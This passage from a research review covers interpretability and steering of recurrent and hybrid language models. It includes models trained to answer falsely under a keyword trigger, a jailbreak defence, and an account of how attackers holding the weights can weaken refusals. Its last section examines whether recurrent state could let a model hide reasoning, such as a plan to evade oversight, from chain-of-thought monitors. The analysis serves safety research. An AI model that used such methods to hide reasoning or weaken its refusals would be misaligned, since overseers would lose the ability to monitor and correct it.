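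In a Transformer, researchers usually add the vector again at every new token, whereas a change to a recurrent state persists, fading as the layer decays its memory. Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state only once, at the last token before the reply to "Tell me a story about dogs". A vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French, and one made from "Write about hate" and "Write about love" produced a sullen story. When the multiplier was too large, a vector for the style of a text message produced only "U ok?" instead of a story. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

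Changing the state just before the reply, after the model has processed the prompt, avoids a weakness of initial-state tuning. In Young's experiments, the effect of a trained initial state had almost disappeared by the end of the prompt.

### Reading predictions and hidden knowledge

The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers train a linear transformation for each layer so that the model's output layer can convert its activations into a prediction close to the final one. The older logit lens applies the output layer directly to the activations, without this training.

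Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. As in Transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. At the same relative depth, Mamba's predictions were worse than those of RWKV and the Pythia Transformers. Paulo and colleagues suspect this is because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn activations into predictions. In Mamba's early layers, the lens mostly returns the token the model has just read.

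A harder test is to recover an answer that the model does not give. Paulo and colleagues used LoRA to train Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. The researchers then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise correct answers on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. They tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

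The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six kinds of probe, average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and from 0.66 to 0.75 for BTLM. (The paper's summary gives 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but that probe's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71.) On two arithmetic tasks, the probes scored close to 0.5 in both models.

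Mamba did slightly worse on a related test of whether an unusual pattern of activations reveals that the model is in its false mode. It scored between 0.76 and 0.82, while BTLM scored between 0.81 and 0.85. So hidden knowledge is about as accessible in Mamba as in a comparable Transformer, at least when a known keyword triggers the falsehood. A model of either architecture might be harder to read if it had learned to deceive in some other way.

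### Amplifying a supposed bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve Mamba's general performance by steering. They argue that information in the model passes through a few dominant groups of activations, which limit what it can do. The procedure for the 130-million-parameter Mamba was as follows:

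1. Measure how each layer uses its parameters. Layer 20 stood out with a spike in entropy, which the researchers interpret as a bottleneck.
2. Within that layer, find the activations that vary most with the step size Δ. This selected 668 of 768.
3. Set each of these to zero in turn and measure the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text.
4. While the model runs, multiply the 435 most important activations by 5 and another 155 by 2.

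The researchers chose these settings on general text and used them unchanged on six benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models. The table gives the average score on three RULER tests for different sizes of Mamba. Stable-Mamba is a redesigned version that the researchers trained from scratch.

| Size | Mamba | Steered Mamba | Stable-Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 72.6 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
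| 1.4B | 84.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| 2.8B | 85.1 | 86.8 | 97.6 |

Steering improved the smallest model by 5.8 points and the others by less than two points. The proposed explanation, a narrow bottleneck, is also doubtful because the method amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 activations (77%).

The result on instruction following is inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.5%, on IFEval, but in their comparison of different layers, the steered and unsteered models both scored 72.5% on that benchmark. The scores in that comparison also measure how accurately the model predicted the next token, not whether its answers obeyed the instructions. The paper therefore gives little reason to think that this kind of steering makes Mamba follow instructions better.

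The long-context tests used short texts, with 1,000 tokens for RULER and at most 256 for LongBench v2, on which nearly every Mamba variant scored 100%.

Stable-Mamba was meant to confirm that the bottleneck had held the original model back. It combines seven changes, which Mohan and colleagues acknowledge they did not test separately because they lacked the compute. One change adds sparse attention, which could improve retrieval even if the bottleneck did not exist.

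### Finding and changing a fact

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied where Mamba 2.8B retrieves facts it learned in pretraining and compared it with Pythia 2.8B.

They used activation patching. The model first reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" and predicts basketball. It then reads the same sentence about Pelé and predicts soccer. In a third run, the researchers keep Pelé in the prompt but replace one internal vector with its value from the Jordan run. If the probability of "basketball" recovers, that vector carried the fact. The share recovered is

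(P_patched − P_Pelé) / (P_Jordan − P_Pelé)

where each P is the probability of "basketball". If it is 0.80 with Jordan, 0.05 with Pelé and 0.50 after patching, the vector restored 60% of the difference.

Across 400 facts, Mamba's recall depended on the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers and on the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Earlier work had found the same pattern in Transformers. The main difference is that a Transformer's feed-forward layers contribute to recall mostly at the name, while no single component of Mamba specialises in this way.

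The researchers then edited facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix W. It treats the matrix as a lookup table, with a key k for the subject and a value v that leads to the new answer. The simplest change that makes W return v for k is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

ROME's update has the same form as the delta rule, but ROME changes the weights once, while Gated DeltaNet updates its state at every token. ROME also tries to limit changes to other facts.

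Sen Sharma and colleagues tried 2,000 factual edits at each layer of Mamba, such as making the model answer that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. They counted an edit as effective if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked that the edit still worked when the prompt was reworded and that it didn't change similar facts. Edits to any of Mamba's three large projections could do well on all three tests in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection worked best.

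Researchers commonly block attention between two chosen tokens in a Transformer to see whether the later one uses the earlier one. This method carried over only in part to Mamba, where the convolution and the state mix earlier tokens together. Researchers could only block a token's influence on all later tokens at once. An investigator overseeing a model can therefore cut the link between a system prompt and one word of a Transformer's reply, but has no equally precise way to do so in Mamba.

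### Refusal in four kinds of model

Steering had little effect on refusal in the Mamba model that Paulo and colleagues tested. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports much stronger results with newer models. The study covered Falcon-Mamba 7B, the Transformers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the recurrent RWKV-6, and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid of Mamba and attention.

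In Falcon-Mamba, linear probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with matching wording and length. A probe on the output of the Mamba layers reached an AUROC of 0.99, and one on the step size Δ reached 0.95. A probe given only surface features scored 0.54.

Next, they asked whether different architectures represent harm in the same way. They fitted a rotation that maps one model's activations onto another's. A rotation can't stretch or bend a space, so it is less likely than a more flexible map to create a match between unrelated representations. A probe trained on a Transformer still worked after the rotation. On the hardest category of requests, which they had left out of training, it scored 0.75, against 0.78 for the target model's own probe. Transferred directions also changed how often the target model refused, though the effect was weaker in RWKV-6.

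Directions estimated from a layer's output before it joins the residual stream controlled refusal, while directions estimated from the residual stream itself made the text incoherent. This might explain the weak effect on refusal in the older Mamba, since Paulo and colleagues used the residual stream. But earlier studies successfully steered refusal in Transformers using directions from the residual stream, so the difference may depend on the details of the method.

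Bosco and Srinivasan also built a defence that strengthens the refusal direction whenever a probe flags a request. On Falcon-Mamba, it cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98% to 5%. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe flagged a request worked just as well, so the benefit came from detection, not steering. Developers can use a harm detector built for a Transformer to help monitor a recurrent model. Attackers with access to the weights can weaken a recurrent model's refusals by changing its activations, as they can with a Transformer.

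Attacks through the input are a separate concern: researchers reported in January 2026 that adversarial text can damage what a Mamba model's state retains.

### Steering an agent built on Qwen3.5

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered the hybrid model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Yap first trained nine sparse autoencoders on the model's residual stream, each of which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the activation itself. Yap then trained probes on the features and converted each probe into a steering vector.

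The model worked through 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table shows how a vector for autonomy affected the average number of calls per task.

| When Yap added the vector | Questions to the user | Other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| During the prompt and the reply | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| During the prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
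| During the reply only | 0.74 | 0.32 |

This large effect shows that steering can change how a modern hybrid acts as an agent. Steering at two and a half times the strength used here broke the model, and it made no tool calls.

Steering only the reply had no statistically significant effect. Yap concludes that the model commits to a course of action while reading the prompt and carries it forward in its recurrent state. The experiment cannot establish that the recurrent state is what carries it, because steering the prompt also changes the keys and values in the attention cache. Steering both the prompt and the reply had a larger effect than steering the prompt alone, so steering the reply may matter once the prompt has been steered. A better test would combine the recurrent states from a steered run with the attention cache from an unsteered one, and then the reverse.

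The vectors were also less specific than their names suggest. Yap made vectors for five traits, and all five vectors, including the one for deference, made the model ask the user less often. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but only the vector for eagerness to use tools increased tool use. A probe can therefore detect a trait accurately without providing a way to control it. Yap did not test random vectors of the same size, so some of the drop in questions may come from disturbing the model rather than from the traits.

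*Qwen-Scope* (2026) adds to the tools for such work with sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, four of them Qwen3.5 hybrids. But as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, these autoencoders cover only the residual stream. They can therefore show what a recurrent layer passes on, but not what remains in its state.

### Could the state hide reasoning?

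Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. The text is useful to a monitor partly because a Transformer cannot do a long series of dependent steps without it. A plan to evade oversight, for instance, would probably take many such steps. A recurrent state passes from token to token outside the text, so it might let a model do more of these steps without writing them out.

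A Transformer also carries hidden information forward in its cache, but a result computed in one layer can affect later tokens only in higher layers. It can return to the first layer only through a generated token. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence without writing them out.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. It breaks a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers and finds the longest path that does not pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. If the computation can be organised in several ways, the measure uses the one that makes this path shortest, excluding any that are unreasonably large.

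In a recurrent network, a hidden path can move to the next token as well as up to the next layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give an upper bound on the path's length that grows in proportion to the length of the text, while their bound for a Transformer grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. By this measure, recurrent models look much more worrying.

That bound is too pessimistic for linear recurrent models. If one token multiplies a state by 0.5 and adds 2, and the next multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 1, together they multiply it by 0.4 and add 0.8·2 + 1 = 2.6. A computer can therefore combine two updates into one of the same form without knowing the state. It can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes only 20 rounds for 1,048,576 tokens. This shortcut does not work for older recurrent networks, whose updates are nonlinear.

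*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to classify Mamba and DeltaNet as only moderately deeper than Transformers. The table combines its analysis with the bounds from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

| Design | Growth of hidden depth with text length T |
|---|---|
| Transformer | Logarithm of T |
| Mamba | Logarithm of T |
| DeltaNet | A power of the logarithm of T |
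| Older nonlinear recurrent network | T |
| Model that reasons by feeding its last layer's output back into its first | T times the depth of one full pass |

DeltaNet is deeper than Mamba because combining two of its updates requires multiplying two matrices. With keys of 128 numbers, each entry of the product is a sum of 128 terms, which takes about 8 steps, so twenty rounds take about 160 steps. An entire Transformer layer with a width of 4,096 has a depth of 85 at the same text length, by Sheffield and colleagues' formula. The gap between DeltaNet and the Transformer layer is far smaller than the million steps of the token-by-token calculation would imply.

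Sheffield and colleagues call the extra depth of Kimi K3, which uses a variant of Gated DeltaNet, somewhat concerning, but less so than the same depth from additional layers. The linear update supports that judgement, because what a layer has stored cannot change how that layer processes the next token, except through a written token. Within one layer, the state can add up or rearrange information over a long text, but it can't compute a plan in which each decision depends on the last.

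A linear recurrent model can do some serial computation in its state that a Transformer of fixed depth would have to write out. For example, models whose update allows negative eigenvalues can track a long series of swaps. A monitor could then see the final answer without the steps that led to it.

Depth is also an imperfect measure of hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no DeltaNet layers but scores high because it repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps to its depth. Sheffield and colleagues argue that this rescaling could not contain dangerous reasoning.

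Feeding a model's final activations back into its first layer is much more worrying than adding recurrent layers, although people call both recurrence. A thousand hidden steps of this feedback would make the computation a thousand times as deep as a single pass. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors', but this is not evidence against Mamba or DeltaNet. OpenAI has not disclosed the cause, and the reporting that Sheffield and colleagues mention suggests a Transformer that repeats its layers.

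These arguments limit how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, but they don't show how much it actually does. One direct test would be to have Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid answer problems of increasing length without writing any intermediate steps. Their existing scores don't suggest that the hybrid has a large advantage in unwritten reasoning. The two tied on AIME 2024 after being trained to answer without long reasoning, though they could still write short solutions.
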